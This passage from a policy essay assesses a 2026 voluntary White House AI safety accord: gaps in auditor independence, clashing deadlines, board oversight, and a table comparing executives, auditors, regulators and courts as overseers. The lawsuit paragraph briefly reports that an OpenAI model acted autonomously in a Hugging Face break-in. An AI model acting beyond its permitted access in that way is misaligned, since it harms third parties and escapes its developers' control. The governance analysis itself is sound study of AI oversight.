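Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the audits, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could therefore be hired to assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. The White House left a similar gap in 2023, when seven companies promised outside oversight without saying who would provide it or hold the companies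 accountable (Fortune, 2023).

The dates are also a problem, because the board committees aim to review compliance by 31 January, the same day the minimum standards for internal controls are due. A committee that meets on time may therefore have no completed audit to read, and the standards it is supposed to check may be only days old. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, so even that is not a firm commitment.

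Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that such controls sometimes fail, as one did in the Hugging Face break-in. A committee of OpenAI's board can already halt a release, which is more than the accord calls for.

The best argument for the accord is that better information can help even when nobody outside the company has a veto. In the worked example, raising the accuracy of the company's tests from 70% to 95% cut the loss from 7.2 to 1.2 while the company kept the decision. An auditor who found broken monitoring could provide some of that improvement. A determined board committee could also decide that its duty to ensure problems are fixed is a reason to hold a model until they are.

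But reporting a danger to executives only helps if they act on it. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. Duball relays the newspaper's account of company emails in which executives called for faster testing. If the newspaper's account is right, the company already had a warning, and another report to the same executives might not have changed much. The accord's direct reporting line from the internal team to a board committee could have helped if the committee had been willing to overrule the executives.

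For now, lawsuits may put more pressure on the companies than the accord does. Duball also describes a class action alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated a California law against computer fraud, and that OpenAI is responsible even though its model acted autonomously. If the claim succeeds, OpenAI would be responsible for more of the harm its models cause, but only after the harm had happened.

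The signatories and the White House disagree about how much the accord achieved. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text is compatible with both views. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledge in it that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Such a law would still have to add a standard for auditors, a deadline for their findings and somebody with the power to act on them, all of which the accord lacks.

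### The candidates compared

The last three rows of this table depend on what the law provides. Verifiers would have the access shown only if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, and regulators need statutory power to demand evidence and stop a model.

| Candidate | Information access | Incentives | Legitimacy | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Can question any employee and try any version of a model | Lose revenue from a delay, while outsiders bear most of the harm from a disaster | The people at risk did not choose them | Can stop work or add safeguards at once |
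| Internal safety officers and groups | Follow a model throughout its development | Can lose their jobs for obstructing the executives they check | Hold no public office | Have the skills, but need executives to supply computing power |
| Mission trusts and board committees | Rely mainly on briefings from the company | Usually lose less from a delay than executives do | Mostly choose their own successors | Members have other jobs and limited time |
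| Outside evaluators and auditors | See what the company agrees to show them | May lose access or a contract after a harsh report | Have no mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable | There are too few specialists to examine every model in depth |
| Government testing institutes | Need a company's consent to test a closed model before release | Earn no fees from the companies they test | Answer to elected governments, but have no mandate to decide | Can build difficult tests, but may get only days to run them |
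| Licensed private verifiers | Could read unredacted records and question staff | Would need developers to hire them | Would hold a public licence | Have yet to be set up and licensed |
| Regulators | Can demand evidence from a company | Gain nothing from sales, but may face political pressure | Have a public mandate, provided they explain their decisions | Struggle to hire enough experts |
| Courts | See the evidence that each side presents | Have no stake in whether a model is released | Hold public office and must give reasons | Few judges can interpret a test of hacking ability |
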